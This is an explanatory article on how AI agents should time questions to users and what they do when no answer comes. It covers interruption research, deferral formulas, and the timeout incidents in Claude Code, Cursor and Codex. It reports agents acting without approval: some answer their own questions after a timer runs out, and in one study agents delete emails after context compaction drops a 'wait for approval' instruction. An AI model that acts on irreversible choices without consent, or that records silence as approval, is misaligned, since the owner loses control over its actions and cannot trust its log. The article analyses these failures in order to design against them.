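| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
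| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as full instructions, but most of the benefit was gone if the answer came 30% of the way through the task. In one task, the user wanted a file for spreadsheet analysis, which meant a CSV. Agents that learned this 10% of the way through produced the right file from the start. When they learned it halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

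Answers about inputs lost value more slowly, probably because agents can often find an input themselves. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customers can list the tables and check. The constraint tasks on MCP-Atlas can't be used to judge timing, since even full instructions didn't help, and the context results come from only five pairs.

Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple bound. If V(0) is the value of an answer at the start and C(t) is the share of the work at time t that already depends on the missing information, the answer is worth at most:

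V(t) = V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Almost every step depends on the goal, so C rises quickly. Only some steps depend on a particular input. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo work it has committed to, which is too pessimistic for a task like rewriting a column of dates.

The steep fall for goals also comes from few cases, since the 78% and 50% are 14 and nine successes out of 18 pairs. The tasks took between six and 20 actions, so the 30% point came after six actions at most, which an agent can repeat quickly. Some of the loss may therefore come from agents that stuck to their first approach after the correction, even though they had time to change it.

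The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers at the 90% point were still better than none for goals, inputs and constraints. On MCP-Atlas, most late answers made little difference, and the main sign of harm is the result for inputs at 90%. An agent that has missed the best moment can therefore still gain from asking. The decline on SWE-Bench Pro may be steeper than it looks, though, because some of its tasks took only one action, and in those tasks all five messages arrived at the same point.

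The third set, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. Agents solved at most 29% of its tasks even with full instructions, and the timing of answers about goals had no visible effect.

### When models ask

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let three models question a simulated user during 300 sessions of the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Of the first questions in those 75 sessions, 72% came between 25% and 50% of the way through. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so the questions were not spontaneous.

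The researchers conclude that the models ask about goals too late. But their estimate of the best moment for such a question comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used the office tasks, where early answers about goals hadn't helped. They also measured each question's position as a share of the session's actions, so an agent that asks on its third action and gives up after the sixth is counted as asking halfway through, even though it asked soon after starting. GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, so the study can't show how much asking earlier would have helped.

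The finding that Gemini never asked is harder to discount. A developer who wants an agent to ask questions early may have to build a check into its procedure, such as listing its assumptions about the goal before it changes anything.

### What bad timing does to people

Bailey and Konstan (2006) reason that an interruption should disrupt a person less between two tasks, because the person has released the attention that the first task needed and hasn't yet committed it to the next.

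Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested how much the timing of an interruption matters. They first showed recordings of computer tasks to 25 people, who marked where one step ended and the next began. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that people divided up differently. Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised videos and searched for publications on the web. During some tasks, a news story filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it before they could continue. In the document task, for instance, the story appeared either just after a correction or in the middle of one.

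Students reported 56% more annoyance, 49% more frustration and 55% more time pressure when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best ones. They also felt that the program respected their work less. However, the difference between the best moments and random ones was statistically reliable only for time pressure. An agent may therefore get much of the benefit by avoiding the worst moments, even if it doesn't find the best ones.

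The timing had no significant effect on how long the students spent on their tasks or how quickly they returned to them. The study could have missed small delays, because it recorded times to the nearest second and counted students as back at work once the right window was in front, even if they were still trying to remember what they were about to change. The experiment supports the idea that good timing annoys people less, but it gives no estimate of time saved. The earlier calculation therefore still assumes that a busy owner needs four minutes to return to the agent's conversation.

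### Suggestions at different moments

Two newer studies examined programmers whose AI assistant made suggestions and offered help without being asked. Programmers can ignore these without consequence, but an agent that asks for a decision needs an answer, so people might respond differently.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added an assistant for code quality to Fleet, a program for writing code made by JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal work for five days. It offered help at three moments, 229 times in total:

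- After the developer had committed a change, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's history, they opened the suggestion 52% of the time (155 offers).
- After the developer had given the AI an ambiguous instruction, they opened it 46% of the time, dismissed it 23% of the time and ignored it 31% of the time (35 offers).
- After the developer had rejected an edit by the AI, they opened it 31% of the time and dismissed it 62% of the time (39 offers).

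The researchers attribute the difference between the first and last figures to timing, because a commit ends a unit of work while a rejected edit comes in the middle of one. But the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the finished code. After a rejected edit, it offered more help to a developer who had just turned help down, and one developer compared this to advertising. A fair test of timing would make the same offer at both moments.

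Of the three moments, the one just after an ambiguous instruction is most like the situation in which an agent asks a question. Developers were almost as willing to respond then as after a commit. They had just written to the AI, so they were already thinking about what they wanted from it.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested more triggers. Eighteen computer science students wrote short programs with an assistant that intervened 398 times in total. The students used 53% of the interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They responded most often when they had just pasted in several lines of code (73%), written a comment (69%) or run the program (67%).

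Students ignored about half of the messages the assistant sent when they finished a block of code, such as a loop, even though these messages also came at a boundary. Many of the messages only acknowledged the finished block and offered further help. After running a program, by contrast, students often had an error message and wanted to know what it meant. Eighteen of the disruptions happened while students were writing planned code and only four while they were debugging, although debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions with the assistant.

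### The agent's pauses and the human's

An agent also has pauses between subtasks, after it saves its changes and before it starts the next item on its list. It can stop then without leaving the records half merged, and it can describe exactly what it has done. But its pauses may not coincide with the human's. If the agent finishes copying addresses at 10:12, the owner is still with her customer. When she sits down at 10:25, the agent may be in the middle of an import.

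Developers can confuse the agent's pauses with the human's because the agent can often detect only its own. When Claude Code annoyed users by asking partway through a job whether to continue, it had reached a pause in its own work, not in theirs. In the studies by Kuo and colleagues and Pu and colleagues, the assistant could detect the human's pauses because it ran inside the program where the human worked. An agent working alone in a terminal can't detect the pauses of someone working in a shop.

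If the agent can keep working after it posts a question, it should ask when the owner pauses in their own work, regardless of where it is in its own task. If it has to stop and wait for the answer, it can finish its current step first, as long as that step doesn't depend on the answer.

The moment just after the owner gives the instruction suits both sides. She is still at the screen and thinking about the records, and the agent has built nothing yet. The agent can spend the first minute inspecting the database, then ask about the duplicates, the old table and the email before she leaves. Gulati and colleagues similarly advise confirming goals within the first few actions and asking about inputs in the first half of the task. Another good time to ask is when she comes back to check progress or add an instruction, because she has already switched her attention to the agent and can answer a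 waiting question with little extra effort.

The conflict remains for questions that come up after she leaves. For example, the agent may not learn until 10:05 that 20 pairs of records share a name and an address but nothing else.

### Four ways to deliver a question

Adamczyk and Bailey cite a classification by McFarlane (2002) of four ways to coordinate interruptions. The table applies them to the duplicates.

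| Method | What happens to the question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | It appears as soon as the agent has it | It may interrupt a sale |
| Negotiated | A small sign shows that a question is waiting, and the owner opens it when she likes | She may leave it for hours |
| Mediated | A program waits for a pause, then shows the question | The program may misjudge the pause |
| Scheduled | Questions arrive at agreed times, such as on the hour | The agent may work on a wrong guess until then |

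An agent can combine these methods. Kuo and colleagues tried an early version of their assistant on seven developers, who found it intrusive when the chat window opened by itself. The final version waited for a commit (mediated), then showed a small notice that the developer could open or close (negotiated).

### How software can detect a pause

Software can look for signs that a person has finished a piece of work, such as a commit, a completed program run, a sent email or the end of a meeting. These events leave records that it can read without guessing what the person is thinking. If the agent has access to a shop's till, a completed sale shows that the owner may be free for a moment.

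Software can also look for inactivity, but Pu and colleagues found this unreliable. Their assistant offered help after 30 seconds without typing or cursor movement, on the assumption that an idle person has attention to spare. Students said they were often thinking hard at those moments. The researchers had partly anticipated this, so the assistant waited 30 seconds longer each time a student ignored such an offer. Inactivity is an even weaker sign that the shop's owner is free, because she may leave her keyboard untouched all morning while she is busy elsewhere.

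A third approach is to learn from past behaviour. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, trained a small model on 2,318 code suggestions and on records of how programmers were working when each one appeared. The records covered typing speed, pauses, undo commands and similar activity, but no code. The model estimated the chance that the programmer would accept a suggestion, and the system withheld it if that chance was 10% or less. Programmers who typed fast without pausing were less likely to accept. The best predictor was whether the programmer had recently accepted other suggestions.

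On data set aside for testing, the filter blocked about 42% of the suggestions people had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. In daily use, it blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate for the rest was 34.2%, up from 18.4% before the filter.

Removing bad suggestions can't explain that whole increase. If the filter had blocked 35% of the requests without losing any that people would have accepted, the acceptance rate would have risen from 18.4% to about 28%. Perhaps fewer interruptions made people more willing to accept the suggestions they saw. Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods instead of assigning people at random, so people may also have grown used to the tool or been doing different work. Only nine people used the tool regularly.

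Such a model would also be harder to train on an agent's questions, because an agent may ask the owner only a few a week, while a code editor makes thousands of suggestions. Simple signals, such as a completed sale or the owner opening the agent's window, are more practical in her case.

### Holding a question up to a limit

Even a good detector won't find a pause if the owner doesn't take one. Bounded deferral handles this by holding a message until the owner's next pause or until a set time limit runs out, whichever comes first.

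In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) studied how long such a limit would have to be, using three days of records from 113 people at Microsoft. Each person had set rules for when they counted as busy, based on signals such as computer activity and conversation near the desk. Busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within two minutes.

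Horvitz and colleagues then compared one week of two employees' emails with their busy periods. If alerts had waited up to four minutes, the number arriving during busy periods would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other. They calculated these numbers from the logs and did not test the delays. How long an alert must wait also depends on what counts as busy. An office worker who stops typing for a moment may count as free, but the owner can be with one customer for 20 minutes.

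People don't necessarily want a system that avoids all interruptions by never announcing a message. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off email notifications for a week. Some then checked their email more often and others less. The workers knew that notifications distracted them but still valued knowing what had arrived. An owner who can't rely on her agent to tell her about a question may also keep going back to check.

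### Working out the limit

The limit for a question depends on three quantities:

- s, the minutes the human saves if the question waits for a pause
- p, the chance that the agent's guess is wrong
- g, the minutes it takes to redo each minute of work built on a wrong guess

If the agent works on its guess for t minutes, the expected loss is p × g × t. Waiting pays as long as this is less than s, so the longest worthwhile wait is:

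t = s ÷ (p × g)

Suppose that waiting for a customer to leave saves the owner four minutes, the agent's guess about the duplicates has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, and each minute of work based on a wrong guess takes a minute to redo. The agent should then wait at most 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13 minutes, so if it finds the duplicates at 10:05, it should ask by 10:18. If the customer leaves at 10:15, waiting is worthwhile, because the ten minutes of work lose three minutes on average and waiting saves four. Waiting until 10:25 would lose six minutes on average, which is more than it saves.

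| Situation | s | p | g | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner busy in the shop | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 13 minutes |
| Merged records take three times as long to separate | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 minutes |
| The agent has found evidence that supports its guess | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 40 minutes |
| Owner at the screen | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1 | Under a minute |

The agent usually can't know when the customer will leave. If it waits no more than 13 minutes before asking, a wrong guess wastes at most twice as much time as asking immediately. By 10:18, the agent has lost four minutes in expected rework, and the interruption takes another four minutes of the owner's time, for a total of eight minutes instead of four.

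The agent can do better if it knows something about her day. Waiting one more minute loses 0.3 minutes on average and saves four minutes if a pause comes during that minute, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a pause in that minute is above 7.5%. On a Saturday morning with a queue at the counter, the chance may be lower than that from the start, and holding the question would only add to the rework. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) applies decision theory to the general problem and describes families of functions for which simple tests find the best waiting time.

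The experiment by Gulati and colleagues gives some idea of realistic values for p × g. They measured what share of the agent's actions before each answer didn't appear when it had full instructions. As answers took longer, this share rose from zero to 22% on the office tasks and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. At 22%, the agent could hold the question for 18 minutes, and at 53%, for seven and a half minutes. These shares overstate the waste, because some of the extra actions taught the agent something useful.

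The calculation assumes that the loss grows steadily, which seems to be wrong for questions about goals. On MCP-Atlas, success fell by 28 percentage points when an answer about the goal arrived 30% of the way through the task instead of 10%. If a task takes an hour and a failure wastes 120 minutes, that 12-minute delay adds an expected loss of about 34 minutes, or nearly three for each minute of waiting. At that rate, less than a minute and a half of waiting cancels a saving of four minutes. If the agent discovers that it may have misunderstood what the owner wants, it should ask her at once.

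The formula also treats the agent's time as equal to the owner's. If she doesn't need the records until tomorrow, she loses little when the agent redoes ten minutes of work overnight, so the agent can wait much longer to ask. The limit doesn't apply in this form if the agent can leave the duplicates alone and do other work, because then none of its work depends on the guess.

An agent holding several questions should have a shorter waiting limit than it would for any one of them alone. The expected losses add up, but the owner saves the four minutes only once, since she can answer all the questions in one visit. If the agent is also working on a second guess that has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, its expected loss rises to 0.4 minutes for each minute it waits, and the limit falls from 13 minutes to ten.

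The owner can use the same numbers to choose a schedule if she prefers to get questions at fixed times. If the agent asks once an hour, a question that comes up at a random moment waits half an hour on average, which adds nine minutes of rework to save four minutes. For questions like the one about duplicates, the fixed times would have to be less than about 27 minutes apart for waiting to save more time than it adds.

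## What the agent does while no answer comes

Even a well-timed question may get no answer. The firm's owner might read the question about the duplicates at 10:18 and forget it when the next customer walks in, or her phone might be in another room. The agent can then wait, work on something that doesn't depend on the answer, act on a fallback, or stop and report what it has left undone.

### Choosing by what the agent can undo

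The choice depends mainly on whether the agent can undo the act and whether other work depends on the decision.

| | Other work depends on the decision | No other work depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can undo the act | Act on a fallback, note it and carry on | Leave it until last, then act on a fallback |
| The agent can't undo the act | Do all the other work, then wait or stop and report | Leave it undone, finish the rest and report |

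One question can offer both kinds of act. Nobody can restore a deleted table, but the owner can still delete next week a table that the agent leaves alone today. An agent can therefore often find a safe fallback even when one of the possible answers is dangerous. For the four decisions about the customer records, it could do the following:

| Decision | Can the agent undo it? | Does other work depend on it? | While the owner is silent |
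|---|---|---|---|
| Date format | Yes, in minutes | Yes, the import needs a format | Use day first and import the records |
| Duplicates | A merge only with difficulty | Yes, each invoice must point to a customer record | Import every pair as separate records |
| Old table | Not a deletion | No | Leave it where it is |
| Email to customers | No | No | Send nothing |

None of these decisions forces the agent to stop. If, for example, the new system let a firm choose its date format only once, before the first import, the agent could still prepare the files, but it would have to wait for her answer before loading them.

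Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If the provider will erase the old database when the firm's contract ends at midnight, the table will be lost unless somebody acts. The agent should mention the deadline in its question. If it still has no answer by the evening, it can save a copy of the table so the owner can decide later whether to keep it.

### Why the fallback may differ from the likeliest answer

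An agent's proposed default is the answer it thinks is right. A fallback also has to do little damage if it is wrong, because nobody has checked it. The agent can compare fallbacks by their average loss, p × L, as it does when deciding whether to ask. The figures below are invented.

| Decision | Fallback | p | L | Average loss, p × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date format | Day first | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
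| Duplicates | Merge | 0.3 | 120 | 36 |
| Duplicates | Leave separate | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Old table | Delete | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Old table | Leave in place | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Email | Send | 0.4 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Email | Send nothing | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |

The agent thinks the owner probably wants the duplicates merged, so it can recommend merging. Until she answers, though, it should leave them separate, because merging them later takes ten minutes and undoing a merge takes two hours. It should also hold the email, since she probably wants it sent but can still send it tomorrow.

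### How long to wait before using a fallback

An agent should first do the work that doesn't depend on the answer. Once that runs out, every further minute of waiting delays the job. Let d be the cost of one minute of delay, in minutes of the owner's time. If the agent can't predict when she will answer, a reasonable limit on the wait is:

t = p × L ÷ d

The agent waits until the loss from the delay equals the average loss from acting on the fallback, and then acts on the fallback. If the person answers earlier, the agent loses less by waiting than it would have lost on average by acting immediately. If she never answers, it loses twice as much on average as it would have by acting immediately.

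If she loses a full minute for each minute of delay (d = 1), the agent should wait one minute before using the day-first format and seven before importing the duplicates as separate records. If she doesn't need the records until tomorrow and d is only 0.1, the limits grow to ten minutes and 70 minutes. The agent should apply the formula only to the fallback with the smallest average loss. Otherwise, it would conclude that it may email every customer after 400 minutes of silence, even though it can choose not to send anything.

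A single time limit will therefore be too short for some questions and too long for others. With these figures, the agent should wait 60 seconds for an answer about the date format, but seven minutes before importing the duplicates as separate records.

### Claude Code's 60-second timer

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, which put a 60-second timer on the agent's questions. If nobody answered in time, the model received a message that there had been no response, that the user might be away from the keyboard, and that it should proceed using its best judgement. These details come from nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece that summarises the developer Olaf Alders's examination of the program's code. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 seconds the question appeared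 to have no time limit. The release notes listed 30 changes but didn't mention the timer.

Users quickly noticed the agent answering its own questions. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* describes this happening repeatedly before the writer found out why. On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour on GitHub as issue 73125, which drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. At first, users could turn the timer off only through an undocumented setting they learned about from one another in that discussion.

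About two days after Nogin's report, Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200. Claude Code no longer continues without an answer unless the user turns on a time limit, according to the release notes. The user can choose 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or "never", which is the default. According to Anthropic's settings page from July, Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own files, so opening someone else's project can't start the timer.

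Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool, said on Hacker News that he added the timer after getting a lot of feedback that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Colleagues at Anthropic liked the change, but he agreed that it should have been optional and listed in the release notes. One user replied that the problem was real. He had left Claude Code with work he hoped would take hours and returned to find it had asked a question early on and stopped.

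One group had lost hours to waiting agents and the other had suffered wrong guesses caused by the timer, but nobody published figures on either. The 384 thumbs-up on the issue show that many users objected to the timer, but not how many preferred it, since people who liked it had little reason to visit the issue.

Shihipar also wrote that he had not really intended the question tool as a safety gate, although some users had come to rely on it as one. The timer never applied to permission prompts, so the title of nocode.tech's piece overstates what happened. But the piece is right that some people let Claude Code run commands without permission prompts, and for them the questions were the only gate left. If one of these users steps away just as the agent asks whether to delete or archive the old table, and the model decides on deletion after a minute, nothing else stops it.

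### What the timer submits

Accounts differ on what happens when the time to answer runs out. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* reports that Claude Code picks an answer for the user. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, writes that it uses the preselected option, which suggests that the agent's recommendation becomes the answer by default.

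According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, the timer submits whatever options the user had already selected. Tsukuboshi may mean the same thing, since the English version is a machine translation and its wording may be inexact. If the user hasn't selected anything for a question, there is nothing to submit, and in version 2.1.198 the model then had to use its own judgement. According to nocode.tech, it also guessed the missing answers when the user had answered only some of the questions in a set.

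Someone may select an option before they have made a final decision. The owner might click "delete", wonder whether her accountant still needs the table, and phone him. If she has set a five-minute limit and the call takes longer, Claude Code could submit "delete" even though she never confirmed it.

### False skips in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. When a user presses the Skip button on a question, the agent receives the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". In April 2026, Baillie reported in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that agents sometimes received the same message when nobody had pressed anything.

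The first false skip came 44 seconds after the question, during an overnight session. Baillie then ran eight tests over about 15 hours, leaving different numbers and types of questions unanswered. All eight ended in a false skip, after between 18 minutes and three hours 17 minutes. The same type of question set took more than seven times as long in one run as in another, so neither a fixed timer nor the number of questions explained the delays. In at least one case, the skip came while Baillie was typing answers, which the agent never received.

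Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. While a question is open, the program on the user's computer keeps a request for the answer pending. If the connection to Cursor's servers dropped after a period of inactivity, the program did not detect the drop, and the request ended with an empty result, which the software converted into the skip message. The agent could not tell a lost connection from a deliberate skip because both produced the same text.

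Cursor may have had both a connection bug and a deliberate timer, and users could not tell which one had affected them. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a member of Cursor's staff treated the timeout as an intended default that suited most users, and acknowledged that the model interpreted it as a skip. In June, staff told the user who had started *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user then tested version 3.7.40 by leaving the question untouched, leaving an answer half-typed, and selecting an option without confirming it. All three tests ended in the skip message.

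The question also stayed on the screen after the agent had continued without an answer. One user woke a sleeping computer to find that the agent had already changed the files, though the questionnaire still seemed open. Submitting late answers through it could leave the chat stuck, as if the agent were still working. Staff suggested sending them in an ordinary message, which the agent would read.

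Staff later told Baillie that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting and the same question stays open if the connection drops. They did not add a separate timeout message because they had made it impossible for a skip to appear without the user's action. That fixes the known fault, but if another bug produces an empty result, the agent may again mistake it for a decision.

An agent that is waiting for an answer should make that obvious. In August, a user of Cursor 3.15 reported in *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs* that the session appeared frozen. Cursor's staff replied that the progress indicator stops because the agent pauses for an answer. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the software that connects applications to Codex has a separate status for this, so an application can show that a conversation is waiting for approval.

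### Separate return values for separate events

When a question gets no answer, the result the tool returns to the agent needs to include both what happened and what the agent may do next. Cursor returned the same result whether the user deliberately skipped a question or never responded, so the agent treated silence as permission to continue. Claude Code's first timer returned a message that nobody had responded, but it included the same instruction to proceed whatever the question was about.

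| What happened | What the agent should receive | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner answered | Her answer, paired with the question | Follow the answer |
| She answered part of a set | Those answers and a list of the open questions | Follow the answers and treat the rest as unanswered |
| She declined to answer | A notice that she declined, with any comment | Use its judgement on anything it can undo, and leave the rest undone |
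| Time ran out | A notice that no answer came, and how long the question was open | Use the fallback |
| The connection failed | A notice that she may not have seen the question, or that her answer may be lost | Restore the question before counting any time as silence |

Declining a question differs from silence in a way that matters, because an owner who presses Skip has probably seen the question and is leaving the choice to the agent. A skip justifies using the agent's preferred date format, but it's weak evidence that she wants the old table deleted, since she may not have had time to think about the question.

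When its timer runs out, Claude Code submits any answers the person has entered but not confirmed. Cursor threw them away, so people lost answers they had spent time working out. A better design would save them as a draft, keep the question open and tell the agent only that the person has started to answer.

Permission prompts already follow the table more closely. OpenAI's software distinguishes between accepting an action, declining it and cancelling the request. But some approvals for connected apps use the same kind of request as ordinary questions, with options such as "Accept" and "Decline". A developer who adds a timer to questions has to exclude these approvals, or a timeout could approve an action. Claude Code has a separate deadline for certain other dialogs, such as those it forwards to another device. When that deadline passes, Claude Code cancels the dialog and continues with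 a default that takes no action.

### Why silence is not consent

The agent can't infer what the owner wants from her silence, because she may disagree or may not have seen the question. If the agent uses the day-first format after a minute without an answer, it is guessing, and it should log "no answer, used day first" instead of "approved". Otherwise, anyone who checks the log later will think she made the decision.

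The owner can give consent in advance, for example by telling the agent, "If I don't answer within ten minutes, use the format on the invoices." The agent then follows an instruction that covers only the date format. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, recommends putting such rules in the agent's standing instructions. The suggested text lets the agent choose the narrowest option for research that changes nothing, but requires it to stop and wait before deleting anything, making purchases, messaging other people or making other changes.

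The owner can also tell the agent when she will be away. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion tells agents, for example, to work for the next two hours while the commenter makes dinner, and says this usually works well. An agent that knows its owner will be gone for two hours can leave irreversible decisions until she returns.

### Questions that don't stop the work

A timer addresses a problem caused mainly by the question blocking the agent. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes the same blocking in Codex, which originally paused when it needed input and waited for the application to respond. An agent that asks asynchronously doesn't have to pause.

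The time saved by an asynchronous question depends on how much work the agent can do while it waits. If the owner answers after T minutes and the agent has W minutes of work that doesn't depend on the answer, a blocking question delays the job by T minutes. An asynchronous question delays it by T − W minutes, or not at all if W is larger than T. For example, the agent might have 50 minutes of work copying names, addresses and payment notes. If the owner answers after 20 minutes, the job isn't delayed. If she answers after two hours, it is delayed by 70 minutes instead of 120.

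In early September 2026, OpenAI's developers added asynchronous questions to a test version of Codex CLI, the edition of Codex that runs in a terminal. Vaughan, in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, describes the feature from the developers' code changes ("TUI" means a text-based interface in a terminal). The process is as follows:

1. The agent sends a question, with suggested answers if it has any, and carries on working.
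2. The screen shows how many questions are pending, without opening them.
3. The person opens a question when they like and picks an answer, types their own or skips it. They can move between several questions without losing unfinished answers.
4. The answer reaches the agent only after the person has sent it or added it to a queue of messages.

Unfinished answers also remain if the connection drops, and the person can't submit or skip a question while the conversation is unavailable. These features address several of the problems Cursor users reported. As of 5 September, OpenAI had not released them in a stable version, and Vaughan reports no measurements of time saved or mistakes prevented.

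With this design, the agent still can't tell whether a person who skips a question has put it off or hasn't noticed it. That does little harm while the agent has other work, but it matters once the agent has to decide whether to use its fallback.

Each question also needs its own identifier, since its answer may arrive after the agent has asked others. The first version of Codex's question tool, which Rao introduced in *Feat: request user input tool*, required an identifier for each question. It allowed up to three questions at a time but advised the model to ask only one unless several independent decisions were blocking its progress.

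Asynchronous questions work only if the agent correctly judges which work depends on the answer. If it links thousands of invoices to the duplicate records and the owner then asks it to merge the records, it may have to redo the links. It should keep a list of the work that depends on each open question, so it can find and correct that work when the answer comes. When the question is about the goal of the task, the agent often has little work it can do without the answer. Answers about the goal can also lose their value quickly, as Gulati and colleagues found, so an agent that doesn't know what the owner wants may do better to wait than to keep working.

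### Codex's timer

Codex can also put a timer on a question. Mercer, a pen name used by the software company Aident, reports that OpenAI documents an optional field for this, autoResolutionMs. If the model sets this field, the application showing the question may resolve the question after that many milliseconds. In Codex's planning mode, the agent can therefore receive an answer after 60 seconds even though the person hasn't chosen one. As of 31 July 2026, OpenAI offered no setting to turn the timer off, and a request for one was still open.

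Mercer suggests two workarounds. Users can tell the model in its standing instructions never to fill in the field, though some report that it occasionally still does. They can also install a small program that removes the field from every question before it reaches the screen, which is more reliable because it works even when the model fills in the field. Removing the question tool would also stop the timer, but the agent might then guess instead of asking.

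The asynchronous version also shows a countdown on new questions. The countdown disappears when the person opens the question or starts to type, so they can think about the answer without a time limit. Claude Code's original timer would have caused less trouble with this rule, although the rule would not have helped a person who was away. Vaughan does not say what the agent receives if the countdown ends.

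The timer on an asynchronous question should start when the agent runs out of other work rather than when the question appears, because waiting for an answer doesn't delay the agent until then. In the example above, the agent would copy records for 50 minutes, then start the seven-minute wait before importing the duplicates as separate records.

### Stopping with a report

If the owner still hasn't answered when the agent has done everything it safely can, it should stop and report. For unattended work on code, Vaughan suggests that the agent choose the most conservative interpretation and leave a note in the file at the place where it did so. The owner is unlikely to look inside files, so in her case the report has to contain the same information:

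> The customer records are in the new system. You hadn't answered my questions, so I used day-first dates, as on your invoices, and kept all 200 pairs of possible duplicates separate. The old table is still in place, and I haven't emailed anyone. I can change the dates or merge the duplicates in about ten minutes. Could you hold off on cancelling the old database until you've decided what to do with the table?

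In the report, the agent separates the choices it made from the ones it left for her, and says which of her actions could remove an option. If the report contained only its first sentence, she might assume the agent had settled everything and cancel the database that afternoon.

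## Keeping an unanswered question open and asking it again

An agent can list undecided questions in its final report only if it still has a record of them. Suppose it asks the owner which date format to use and whether to archive or delete the old customer table, and she replies, "day first is fine." If the agent counts her message as a reply to both questions, it drops the table question from its record even though she hasn't decided.

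### How questions get lost

People often reply to an agent with a new request instead of an answer. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested how 27 voice model configurations handled this. The models led callers through fixed steps for tasks such as filing an insurance claim, and some callers interrupted to ask about something unrelated, such as unpaid invoices. To pass, a reply had to deal with the new request and then return to the step the model had left. Depending on the model, 65% to 90% of replies passed. The conversations were synthetic, and the graders looked only at the first reply after each interruption, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent would still return to its question an hour later.

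In a long session, the question also scrolls off the screen as newer ones appear below it. Some instructions then prevent the agent from asking it again. Deng and colleagues, for example, tell their question-writing model not to repeat previous questions. This stops it from asking again about something the user has settled, but taken literally, the rule also covers questions the user overlooked.

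A crash or a change of agent can remove a question too. *Nexus* (2026) describes software in which an agent can ask questions asynchronously, but the waiting task is lost if the process fails. According to *Interactive Input*, Pimcore's guide to its question tool, switching to another agent cancels the first agent's pending questions.

The agent's own record can also shrink. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears the limit, the program replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it to wait for their approval before acting. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30,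 the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

The agent in that experiment had made a proposal and was waiting for a decision, much like an agent with a pending question. The summary turned the proposal into a job to carry out.

### A list outside the conversation

The remedy is to keep pending questions in a separate file or database that compaction doesn't change. Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy for users' instructions. When the models writing the summaries decided what to keep, only 17% of the instructions survived on average. When a separate step copied the instructions from the history and attached them to the summary, over 90% survived.

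The loss may be smaller in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 such instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judging model. Instructions about how to work or what not to do were lost about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover those descriptions from the files it has already made, but it can't recover a pending question that way, because the old table looks the same whether or not anyone has asked the owner about it.

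A program can also preserve open questions when it summarizes a conversation by handling them separately. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent for operating computers that keeps an open exchange in full until the response arrives and lists open items in each summary. But if a time-out counts as a response, the exchange is closed, and the question is kept only if the summary includes it.

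The list needs one entry for each question. At 10:02, the entry for the old table might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | After the move, should I archive the old customer table or delete it? |
| Reason | Nobody can restore a deleted table, and the owner knows who may still need it |
| Proposed default | Archive it in the old database |
| Fallback on silence | Leave it where it is |
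| Dependent work | None |
| Time asked | 10:00, no repeats yet |
| State | Open |

A question can be in one of four states:

- **Open:** nobody has decided yet.
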